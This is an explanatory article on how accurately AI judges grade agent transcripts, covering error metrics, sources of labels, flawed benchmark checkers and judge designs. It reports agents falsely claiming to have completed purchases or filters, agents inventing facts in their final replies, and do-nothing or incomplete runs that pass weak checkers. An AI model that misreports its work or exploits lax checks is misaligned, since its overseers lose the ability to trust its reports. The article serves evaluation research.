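# How accurately AI judges decide whether an agent completed its task

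## Agent transcripts and the judges that grade them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting in an environment such as a web browser, a phone, a desktop computer or a set of software tools. It looks at the result of each action before choosing the next. A task is an instruction plus a standard for success, and one attempt at a task is a run. Every run produces a transcript (many papers say "trajectory"), which is a step-by-step record of what the agent observed, how it reasoned, what it did and what it told the user at the end. Developers increasingly use a second language model, the judge, to decide whether the agent did what the user asked. The judge reads the transcript and returns a pass or a fail.

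In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested six types of judge on 931 phone-agent runs that people had already labelled. The judges got between 9% and 24% of the runs wrong, depending on the method and the underlying model.

### A run that stops at the cart

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest electric kettle in an online shop. The run goes like this:

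| Step | Observation | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop's home page | I need to find kettles | Search for "electric kettle" |
| 2 | 38 kettles, most popular first | The user wants the cheapest | Sort by price |
| 3 | The same list, with a $24 kettle on top | This is the one | Click "Add to cart" |
| 4 | A banner: "Added to cart" | The purchase is complete | Reply: "I have bought the cheapest kettle, for $24." |

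The shop has no order, so this run failed. A judge that passes it makes a false pass, which means grading a failed run as a success. Failing a run that succeeded is a false fail.

The kettle example is invented, but *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), a collection of 1,302 web transcripts labeled by experts, reports a very similar real case. A user told an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart but stopped without buying it. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal and marked the run as successful.

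Lù and colleagues write oᵢ for what the agent observes at step i, rᵢ for its reasoning and aᵢ for its action. With the closing reply set apart as y, a transcript T of n steps is

T = (o₁, r₁, a₁, o₂, r₂, a₂, …, oₙ, rₙ, y)

In the kettle run, n is 4. Each action changes the state of the environment, and the next observation shows part of that change, usually as a screenshot or the text of a page. The full state, which here includes the shop's order database, is not in T. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, makes the same distinction using a flight-booking agent. The agent may say at the end of the transcript that it booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

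Judges often do not receive even all of T. A typical judge receives the instruction g and a condensed version R(T), perhaps the list of actions and the last screenshot, and returns a verdict J(g, R(T)).

### Who can grade a run, and what it costs

Human graders are the most trusted and the slowest. *Agent-as-a-Judge*, a 2024 paper that graded AI-built software projects in several ways, gives a rare direct comparison of the time and money that human and AI judges need. Its three human evaluators reported 86.5 hours of work in total, which comes to $1,297.50 at $15 an hour. That wage is low for experts, so the real cost would be higher. A plain AI judge did the same job in 11 minutes for $29.63.

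A checker is a program that tests the final state or the agent's answer against fixed rules. For the kettle task, it would look in the shop's database for one new order containing the cheapest kettle. A checker takes very little compute to run, but it takes work to write one for every task and to get access to the state, which a live commercial website will not normally expose. Checkers also make mistakes. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong, including cases where the task itself was broken.

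Judges are attractive because one prompt works for every task. *AutoEval* (2025) reported that judging one phone run costs about 2.2 cents, spread over eight calls to the model. The cost depends heavily on how much text and how many images the judge takes in. Using GPT-5-mini throughout, Wang and colleagues measured 3,500 tokens per transcript for their simplest judge and 21,900 for whichever of the established methods in their comparison used the most tokens.

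An agentic judge can use tools or inspect the environment before it decides. In the kettle case, it could open the order history and find it empty. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) requires at least one step that obtains evidence, verifies something specific or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check, and the result must feed into the verdict. Making extra calls or taking a vote among several models is not enough. Agentic judging can take much longer than plain judging. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, the agentic judge took 118 minutes and the plain judge 11, though the agentic judge cost only slightly more, at $30.58, because it selected what to read while the plain judge read everything. An agentic judge can still be faster than a person. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) evaluated an agent on 32 criteria in about 21 minutes by checking them in parallel, while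 a human designer needed about 60.

The less obvious difficulty is access, because someone has to keep the environment as the agent left it and stop the judge from disturbing it. For their Android tests, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, saved a snapshot of the device when each run ended, so that every inspection started from the same end state, and they restricted their agentic judge to a fixed list of read-only commands.

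### What people do with the verdicts

The simplest use of a judge's verdicts is to score an agent on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. The score is the agent's success rate, the share of its runs that pass.

Developers also use judges' verdicts to select training data. They let an agent attempt many tasks, then train it on what the judge approves. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, did this for iPhone tasks. They collected 737 runs, had a judge rate every step and kept only the steps it rated as progress. Training on those steps raised the agent's successes from 8 to 14 on 52 test tasks, while training on the same runs without the filter raised them to 11. This comparison isolates the judge's contribution, though the test is small.

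In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict becomes the reward. The agent attempts a task repeatedly, receiving 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If the judge passes the kettle run, which ended at the cart, the agent learns to stop there. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent this way, using judges in place of a benchmark's own checker.

Whether false passes or false fails do more harm depends on how the verdicts are used. Lù and colleagues treat false passes as the main danger when verdicts select training data, because each one adds a failed run to the examples to imitate. Pan and colleagues found hints that false fails do more harm when a judge tells an agent, mid-task, whether to try again. A false fail made the agent redo work it had already finished, and the second attempt nearly always failed. After a false pass, the agent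 only missed a chance to retry.

### Why a transcript is harder to grade than an answer

A chatbot's answer to a question contains everything a judge has to grade. In the kettle run, however, the decisive fact is that no observation shows an order confirmation. That is easy to notice in four steps, but real runs are longer. Dong and colleagues put episodes in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, at roughly 30 actions, and the tasks in its successor take a person a median of about 1.6 hours.

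Evidence that an agent completed its task can appear at any point in the run. Wang and colleagues examined 48 runs that nearly every judging method got wrong when GPT-5-mini was the judge. The most common cause, in 12 of the runs, was that the judges relied on the last screenshot and missed evidence of success from earlier in the run. But a judge that only looks for a moment of success would wrongly pass an agent that places an order, opens the order page to check it, and presses "Cancel" by mistake. The judge has to track the state through to the end of the run. For some tasks, checking the final state is not enough either, because the agent may have broken a condition of the task on its way to a result that looks correct.

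The agent writes the reasoning and the reply in a transcript, and it may be mistaken about its own work. In one case that Lù and colleagues describe, a user wanted a search filter on a business system. After several failed attempts, the agent stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded, although it had applied no filter. The judge repeated the claim in its explanation and passed the run. To guard against this, Sun and colleagues designed their judge to sort evidence into two classes. A file read, a database query or a screenshot taken after an action counts as "attested". The agent's completion message counts as "asserted", as does a screenshot from before the action that shows only what the agent was about to do. The judge can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but can never rely on it alone to conclude that the agent met a requirement.

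Some facts do not appear in the transcript. A document on screen can show edits that the agent never saved, and an operation can fail without a warning. Screenshots can also miss changes that did happen, and seven of the 48 hard cases in Wang and colleagues' analysis depended on such changes. If two runs produce identical transcripts but only one left the right state behind, a judge that sees only the transcripts cannot tell them apart, however carefully it reads.

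### Counting a judge's errors

Take 100 runs for which the correct verdicts are known. The agent really succeeded in 40 of them, so the base rate is 40%. Here is an invented judge's record:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run really succeeded | 36 | 4 (false fails) | 40 |
| Run really failed | 12 (false passes) | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

All the usual measures come out of these four cells.

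| Measure | Meaning | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | (36 + 48) / 100 = 84% |
| Precision | Share of the judge's passes that really succeeded | 36 / 48 = 75% |
| Recall | Share of real successes that the judge passes | 36 / 40 = 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of real failures that the judge fails | (36/40 + 48/60) / 2 = 85% |
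| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.68 |

Kappa measures how much a judge agrees with the truth beyond what chance would produce. Here the judge passes 48% of runs, and 40% succeeded. If it chose that 48% at random, it would correctly pass 0.48 × 0.40 = 19.2% of all runs and correctly fail 0.52 × 0.60 = 31.2%, for a total agreement of 50.4%. Kappa is the judge's actual agreement above 50.4%, divided by the 49.6 points between that level and perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means the judge does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

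Several measures are used together because each can make a bad judge look good in a different way. On this set, a judge that fails every run without reading it has 60% accuracy, but its balanced accuracy of 50% and kappa of 0 give a truer picture. A judge that passes every run has 100% recall and an F1 of 0.57, again with a balanced accuracy of 50% and a kappa of 0. Precision is the measure that matters to someone filtering training data, and here a quarter of the approved runs are failures despite the 84% accuracy. Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the judge's behaviour stays the same. All these measures assume two possible verdicts, so grades on a scale, such as 1 to 5, need other measures.

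How a study samples runs also affects its estimates of a judge's accuracy. *TeleGen* (2026), a paper on generating web applications, had a person re-examine 30 runs that an automatic evaluator had passed and 30 that it had failed. The person confirmed 28 of the passes and 26 of the fails, so agreement was 90% and kappa 0.80. The 28 confirmed passes out of 30 give a direct estimate of precision, 93%. Recall within the sample is 28/32, or 88%, but the sample over-represents fails, since the evaluator had passed 493 runs and failed only 154. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes raises the estimate to about 96%.

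### The first judges, in 2024

Two papers from early 2024 set the pattern for grading agents with a model. People still quote their numbers, but the models they used are long out of date and the results are now of historical interest.

In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a web agent and a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Most of the tasks had no single fixed answer, so they gave OpenAI's vision model GPT-4V the task, the agent's reply and screenshots from the run, and asked whether the agent had succeeded. On 300 tasks that three people had also labelled, the judge agreed with the people's consolidated label 75.3% of the time when it saw only the last screenshot (kappa 0.51) and 85.3% when it saw the full run (kappa 0.70). The paper describes the latter as on par with agreement among the human annotators, whose kappa was also 0.70. This comparison slightly favours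 the judge, because the annotators were compared with one another before any discussion, while the judge was compared with the labels they had already reconciled. A single annotator scored against those labels would probably have done better than 0.70.

Pan and colleagues tested judges against the checkers of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites. The judge saw the instruction, the list of actions and the final screenshot. GPT-4V agreed with the checkers on 80.6% of tasks. A two-part design, in which one model described the screenshot in words and GPT-4 reasoned over the description, did slightly better at 82.1%, though later papers, including *AgentRewardBench*, cite 80.6% as the best judge's figure. On Android tasks, where people supplied the correct verdicts, the best judge agreed with them 92.9% of the time.

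The 82.1% can't be compared directly with WebVoyager's 85.3% because the two agents had very different success rates. WebVoyager's agent succeeded on somewhat more than half of its tasks, and the reported kappa implies that chance would have produced about 51% agreement. The agent in the WebArena test succeeded on only 14.4% of tasks, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have agreed with the checkers about 85% of the time, more often than any judge in the paper. Those judges were still useful, as the iPhone experiment showed, but accuracy was a poor measure of what they could do.

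WebVoyager's judging protocol spread widely, with mixed results. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) ran it on newer web agents and found relatively low agreement with people. Many of the errors were false passes, mainly caused by agents making things up in their final replies, and agreement fell as runs grew longer. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), citing that work, puts the disagreement with human labels at 20–40% and recommends human grading until an automatic method has been validated more rigorously. The original 85.3% agreement came from one judge grading one agent's runs of at most 15 steps, so there was little reason to expect it to carry over to other settings.

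### Right verdicts and stable verdicts

A verdict is valid if it is right. A judge is reliable, in the measurement sense, if its verdict stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, such as when it rereads the same transcript or when someone has altered the spacing. A judge that wrongly passes the kettle run ten times out of ten is reliable on that run, but its verdicts are not valid.

The WebVoyager protocol illustrates how a judge can be consistent but inaccurate. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) applied it with GPT-4o, since GPT-4V was no longer in service, and ran the judge three times. The standard deviations of the resulting success rates were all below 0.05, which the paper attributes to the model's high agreement with itself. However, *An Illusion of Progress?* had found that this kind of judge often disagrees with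 people. Averaging three runs reduces random noise but does not correct consistent mistakes.

A judge's error rate is at least half the rate at which it disagrees with itself. Suppose a judge passes a given run with probability p on each reading. Two readings then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Depending on the correct verdict, a single reading is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, and both are at least p(1 − p). So if repeat readings give different verdicts on 10% of runs, at least 5% of the judge's verdicts are wrong. Perfect stability, however, does not guarantee any level of accuracy.

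The literature uses "reliability" loosely. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit from the RAND Corporation, uses the word for both stability and validity. It tests stability by checking whether verdicts stay the same under repetition, new layout, paraphrase and changes of length. It tests validity by rewriting a response so that the correct verdict flips, then checking whether the judge's verdict flips too. A researcher can measure stability by rerunning the judge on the same or altered transcripts, but measuring validity also requires somebody to supply a correct verdict for every agent run in the test set.

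## Where the correct answers come from

Every accuracy figure for a judge comes from comparing its verdicts with a set of labels, and some of those labels are wrong. A wrong label lowers the score of a judge that read the run correctly and raises the score of a judge that made the same mistake as the labeller. Researchers get labels by asking people, running checkers, or deliberately damaging correct runs.

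### People

For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues ran agents built on four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL) on 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. Six web-agent researchers labelled the 1,302 transcripts in a viewer that showed the agent's screenshots, actions and reasoning. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each transcript: did the agent achieve the goal, did it take unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and did it repeat itself without making progress? If the screenshots were not enough to answer a question, the labellers could open the environment. They discussed disagreements and ambiguous runs until they had a clear label.

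A second person labelled only GPT-4o's runs on WebArena, which had 100 tasks in this dataset, and gave the same success label as the first in 89.3% of cases. More than 90% of the transcripts were therefore labelled by only one expert, who may have consulted the others on some of them.

Wang and colleagues put more work into labelling each transcript in MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 phone runs by four agents on 289 tasks in 59 apps. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four of them independently marking each run as a success or a failure. They could review a run as a video or one screenshot at a time. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they discussed disputed runs to agree on a final label. The set is nearly balanced, with 492 successes and 439 failures.

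About half the runs in MobileJudgeBench succeeded, as did about 42% of GPT-4o's WebArena runs, so two people labelling at random at those rates would agree about half the time in either set. Kappa between annotators is therefore about 0.77 for MobileJudgeBench and 0.78 for WebArena, assuming that individuals pass runs at about the same rate as the final labels.

Now suppose a judge matches the final labels on 90% of the phone runs. It looks better than a person, since two people agree on only 88%, but the comparison favours the judge for the same reason as in WebVoyager: the annotators had reconciled their labels before anyone scored the judge. To put the two figures on the same footing, take the simple case of exactly two annotators per run. On 88.4% of runs they agree, and both match the final label (unless they both change their minds). On the other 11.6%, one of them matches it and the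 other does not. An average annotator therefore matches the final label on

88.4% + 11.6% / 2 = 94.2%

of runs. So the judge makes 10 errors per 100 runs where a person makes about 6. With three or four annotators per run the human figure can be somewhat lower, and it flatters people a little, because the annotators helped to set the labels they are scored against. A fairer test would keep one annotator out of the discussion, then score that person and the judge against the label the others settle on. No agreement figure can reveal the runs on which everybody made the same mistake.

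People also agree less when the question depends more on taste. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of open-source projects review code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged years before. They rated about 85% of the 47 as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. METR divides the agents' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for this disagreement.

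### Good runs that checkers fail

Whoever writes a checker has to foresee every acceptable result. Lù and colleagues compared the checkers supplied with their five benchmarks against the experts' labels and found a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so the checkers rejected about 44 of every 100 runs that the experts counted as successes. One WebArena task asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied with a full sentence saying that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The checker accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park", so it marked the run as a failure.

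This is a problem for studies that treat a checker's verdict as the truth. A judge that always agreed with the experts would have a precision of 55.9% against these checkers, because they pass only that share of the runs the experts pass. Nearly half of its passes would be counted as false passes. Its recall would be 83.8%, which is the checkers' own precision against the experts. Pan and colleagues scored their 2024 judges against WebArena's checkers, so some of the verdicts counted as errors in that test may have been correct.

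Coding benchmarks usually check an agent's work with a set of tests. The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks taken from real issues in open-source Python projects. The agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the benchmark runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. A different but equally good fix can fail them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the tasks, in which at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked tasks that its models solved inconsistently, as the review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, about 16% of the benchmark would be affected.

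METR found far fewer cases of tests rejecting correct solutions. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch on only one task. Both results can be true, because a test may be able to reject a correct solution even if none of those 31 patches was one. The maintainers also held the code to their usual quality standards.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which announced the withdrawal, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, some because the tests require details missing from the instructions and others because the tests check too little. The estimate depended on who labelled the tasks. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 tasks to be broken, while AI agents,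 with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%.

### Bad runs that checkers pass

One SWE-bench Verified task concerns how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the developers' fix converts it to text. The benchmark's test only tries the password "secret", which is already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches by AI agents that leave out the conversion. All 25 pass the test but break when the password is a number.

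To find more cases like this, Yu and colleagues added tests in two stages. They first wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the original tests never ran. Then they had a model write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to catch those that still passed. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. Some of those 2,184 may still be correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were at first tied to particular behaviour of the developers' fix. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before the main count, but the count still depends on the revised tests being fair.

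Careful hand-written tests have the same weakness. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, examined DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, whose checkers they consider the strongest they examined. They deleted one block of changes at a time from its reference solutions, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks. In another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, they found a data-processing task whose checker compares five totals but doesn't check which customer a transaction belongs to, so a solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks.

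A checker that compares databases can also reward an agent for doing nothing. In τ-bench, an agent plays a customer-service representative who talks to a simulated customer and has to follow company policy. Some of the airline tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket whose terms don't allow it. The agent should refuse these requests, so the checker looks for an unchanged database. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o.

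The successor, τ²-bench, still has the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested its checkers on 146 airline and banking tasks. On 24 of them, an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison, and on 23 of those it receives full marks because the database comparison is the only check. On 33 more, the checker rejects the do-nothing run but catches only about half of the near misses (runs that skip a required step or get one detail slightly wrong), and it passes at least one on each task. The checker made no mistakes on the remaining 89 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues used only those as a source of labels. This screening is worth copying, although a checker that passes it could still misjudge runs that weren't tested.

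Other runs reach the right database but break the policy or tell the customer something false along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, and found at least one such violation in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes, depending on the model and the type of task. GPT-5 also served as the judge that identified the violations. The researchers read all 131 airline successes it had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They did not review the successes it had left unflagged, so the true share could be higher. In a few passing runs, the benchmark's simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never carried it out.

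### Faults put into correct runs

A researcher can avoid both annotators and unreliable checkers by starting from a run known to be correct and adding a fault to it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and a fixed script that handles every request correctly. A program then makes one change to the script's list of actions, such as leaving out the check on whether the customer is eligible for a refund, and replays the edited list in a fresh copy of the environment. The observations in the faulty transcript are therefore real responses from the environment.

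The method produced 400 transcripts, 100 of them clean and 300 with one of six types of fault. The label for each faulty run records the step where the fault occurs, its type, whether the customer still got the right outcome and whether the final reply changed. Human annotators would produce these labels slowly and make mistakes. Each faulty run also has a clean original, so a researcher can check whether a judge reacts to the fault or would have failed the run anyway. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) applies the same method to agents that read and write medical records.

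The labels are exact only if the original run was correct and the edit broke it. Generic edits often fail to do so. Zhang and colleagues damaged reference solutions for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by cutting the solution script short or corrupting an output file. Of 133 damaged versions, 44 passed the official tests. The researchers checked those 44 and found that 34 still met every requirement of the task. In some, the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. Mohammadi avoids this problem by designing each edit to break a particular rule of the support desk.

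The greater problem is that inserted faults differ from the ones agents make. Mohammadi let a real model handle 60 support requests and found 13 faulty runs. In all 13 the agent stopped too early, a type that makes up only one sixth of the faults in the constructed set. (The rules used to label these runs could not detect two of the six types, so the real mix may be a little wider.) Several of the real cases were also subtler, with the agent looking up the order, stopping, and sending a reply that read as if it had resolved the matter. The constructed version ends with a holding message. A judge that caught 44 of the 50 constructed early stops caught only 6 of the 13 real faults. In real runs, one mistake also tends to lead to another, which a single edit does not reproduce. Constructed faults can show whether a judge can detect a certain kind of error, but they are a poor basis for predicting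 its accuracy on an agent's ordinary work.

### A mixture of methods

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agentic judges, has 155 tasks and 516 transcripts. Its labels come from a combination of several of these sources.

| Part of AJ-Bench | Tasks | Transcripts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, deep questions | 52 | 156 | People, using a scoring guide for each response |
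| Web search, broad questions | 9 | 27 | Majority vote of six models |
| Files and databases | 42 | 229 | Checkers, then a manual pass to correct errors |
| Office software | 52 | 104 | Checkers, then manual inspection of every transcript |

Having people correct a checker's verdicts makes sense. The checker has access to the final state, which people looking at screenshots can miss, and people can recognise an acceptable result that the checker's author did not foresee. The six-model vote is weaker because it scores judges against other judges. One of the six, GPT-5, is also a judge that the benchmark tests. Only about 5% of the transcripts depend on that vote, so the effect on the overall results should be small.

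Shi and colleagues also removed tasks with ambiguous or subjective instructions and tasks whose final state varied between repetitions. For the office tasks, they chose some long successes and some short failures so that a judge could not do well by treating length as a sign of failure. These choices make the labels more trustworthy, but they also make the runs easier to label than those a judge would see in practice, where users give ambiguous instructions.

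### What "completed" means

Labels sometimes disagree because the labellers were answering different questions, in which case the disagreement is not an error. In four more invented runs of the kettle task, the user has also told the agent to ask before paying.

| What the agent did | Right end state | Followed procedure | No side effects | Truthful report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the right kettle without asking first | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
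| Asked, ordered the kettle, and also signed the user up for a newsletter | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asked, ordered the $24 kettle, and said it had cost $19 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asked, found that the payment page was down, and said so | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A checker that looks for the order would pass the first three runs and fail the last. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench gets credit the same way. It leaves the right end state but never tells the customer that the ticket can't be changed.

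Lù and colleagues label success and side effects separately. If an agent buys several irrelevant products when the user asked for one, the run gets a side-effect label, whatever its success label. Wang and colleagues asked their annotators only about success, and they instructed their baseline judge to focus on the outcome and give credit when an agent corrects a mistake. Mohammadi doesn't count the agent's reply as part of the outcome, so if an agent issues a correct refund and then makes an invented promise, the outcome is still right, but the transcript counts as faulty.

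The case for judging by the end state is that users mostly want the result, and there are often many good ways to get there. Procedural rules can also be trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 τ²-bench runs where Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score. But the most frequent violation across all of that model's runs was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn. The instructions forbid this, but few customers would notice it.

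The argument against judging by the result alone is that an agent can get the right result by luck. If it issues a refund without checking eligibility, and the customer happens to be eligible, the final database is correct, but the same habit will eventually refund someone who isn't eligible. Cao and colleagues therefore count a run as a success only if it also passes six further tests, covering the agent's actions, the truth of its statements and its attention to what the user asked. Their figure of 27–78% covers successes with any kind of violation, not just forbidden actions. In the airline runs they read by hand, forbidden actions made up 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model, and false statements about policy or data made up 35% to 65%. They also treat every violation as equally disqualifying, which they name as a limitation.

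Software maintainers apply an even stricter standard. METR found that they would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. Some of those patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had given a false pass. Others worked but were badly written, and these completed the task if it was to fix the bug, but not if it was to produce code that the project would accept.

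A judge's measured accuracy depends on whether it was given the same definition of success as the people or programs that produced the labels. Lù and colleagues gave their own judge the same three questions that their annotators answered. If a judge is told to fail any run that breaks policy, but a researcher scores it against end-state labels, every refund it rightly fails for breaking policy will count as a false fail if the refund happened to reach the correct end state.

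## How judges are built and what evidence they are given

Two judges that use the same model and the same definition of success can still disagree if they are given different parts of the run. A 30-step phone run contains about 30 screenshots, a text description of every screen, 30 actions and the agent's reasoning about each action. The judge's designer decides how much of this to give the model, whether to split it across several calls, and whether the model can use evidence from outside the transcript.

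### Designs that only read

One of the simplest designs gives the judge all its evidence in a single prompt. Lù and colleagues include the instruction, the agent's reasoning and action at every step, and the final page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's buttons, fields and labels). In one reply, the model explains its reasoning and then answers three questions, about success, side effects and repetition. For the kettle run, such a judge would receive the list of actions, the "Added to cart" banner and the agent's claim to have bought the kettle.

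A judge can also work from the last screen alone. A3, a phone benchmark, has a final-state mode in which a model gets the last screenshot and a text list of what is on it, then judges whether the agent reached the goal. This takes little compute, but the judge can't see anything that happened earlier.

Wang and colleagues built a simple judge that reviews the whole run. Its prompt lists the agent's actions in order and places each screenshot after the step it belongs to. It includes up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots, always including the first and last, each shrunk to 600 pixels on the long side. The instructions tell the model to count a success in the middle of a run unless the agent later undid it. The model returns a 1 or a 0, a confidence level and a short reason.

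Some judges read text instead of screenshots. The judge from AndroidArena, another phone benchmark, reads a chronological list of actions and screen elements. NNetNav, a method for training web agents, uses one model to describe how each page differs from the one before and a second to rate the run from 1 to 5 based on those descriptions. A rating of 4 or more counts as a pass.

A3's other mode starts with a call that turns the instruction into a list of required sub-goals, each a state that the run has to reach. For the kettle task, these might be a list sorted by price, the cheapest kettle in the cart and a placed order. The judge then moves a window along the screenshots and checks whether the agent reached each state. The kettle run would reach the first two but not the third. If the first call leaves out "a placed order", the later checks won't test for it.

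WebJudge, the judge introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?*, is built for long web runs and works in three steps:

1. A model extracts the key points of the task from the instruction. The prompt tells it not to add anything the user didn't state.
2. In a separate call for each screenshot, the model describes the picture and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Only screenshots with a score of 3 or more go forward.
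3. A final call receives the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, and returns success or failure.

WebJudge ignores the agent's closing reply, because agents often make things up there. Judging a run with 100 screenshots takes 102 model calls, so its developers trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to score the screenshots, which leaves two calls to a large model. The prompts also contain strict rules about what counts as success. If a task uses a word such as "cheapest", the agent has to "go through the sort function", so an agent that found the cheapest kettle by reading several pages of unsorted results could fail.

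The most elaborate of these designs is Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*). It first writes a rubric, a list of criteria worth points, from the instruction alone. Rosset and colleagues found that a model that writes the rubric and grades the run in the same call fits the criteria to whatever the agent did. The verifier then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant ones. It grades the run against the rubric twice, once from the actions and once with the screenshots, and compares the grades to catch claims the screenshots don't support. A further pass looks for side effects, such as a warranty the user didn't ask for.

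The Universal Verifier returns a process score between 0 and 1, a pass-or-fail verdict, and a diagnosis of what went wrong. An agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login wall can get a full process score and still fail. The verifier only reads recorded runs and never acts in the environment.

### What each input adds

Lù and colleagues ran their single-prompt judge on GPT-4o mini with four versions of the final page. All figures are percentages.

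| Final page given as | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and screenshot | 62.1 | 81.7 | 70.6 |
| Text only | 61.5 | 86.1 | 71.7 |
| Screenshot only | 64.5 | 78.3 | 70.8 |
| No page | 60.7 | 73.9 | 66.7 |

When this judge was not shown the page at all, its F1 fell by only four or five points, so it got most of its information from the agent's reasoning and actions.

Adding page text to the screenshot lowered the precision of one small model used as a judge from 64.5% to 62.1%. Lù and colleagues take this as a sign that extra information distracts the judge, but a difference of 2.4 points in one small model is weak evidence. Their figures for repetition are more convincing. The same judge caught 59% of the runs in which the agent kept repeating itself when the judge saw neither the screenshot nor the page text, but only 17% when it saw both.

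Their main results cover four models that can read both formats, and the pattern there is steadier. All four had higher recall with page text than with a screenshot, by 3 to 8 points. GPT-4o was also more precise with text, but the other three were slightly to moderately more precise with the screenshot.

Showing a judge more of the run improves accuracy more than showing it the last page in two formats. When Wang and colleagues gave judges up to 48 screenshots instead of only the last one, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. Only 1.3% of the phone runs have more than 48 screenshots, so the judges nearly always saw the whole run. In 2024, He and colleagues had found a gain of 10 points when they gave GPT-4V the full run.

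GPT-5-mini judged almost as accurately with eight screenshots (89.6%) as with up to 48 (90.8%), but its accuracy was only 83.8% with one. Choosing the eight by event, such as typing or switching apps, did no better than spacing them evenly (89.3%).

Wang and colleagues also varied the number and size of the screenshots together, keeping the total number of pixels the same in every row of this table.

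| Maximum screenshots | Size of each | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Accuracy, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| 12 | 1/4 of the pixels | 86.7% | 90.3% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 85.7% | 90.8% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 82.5% | 86.7% |

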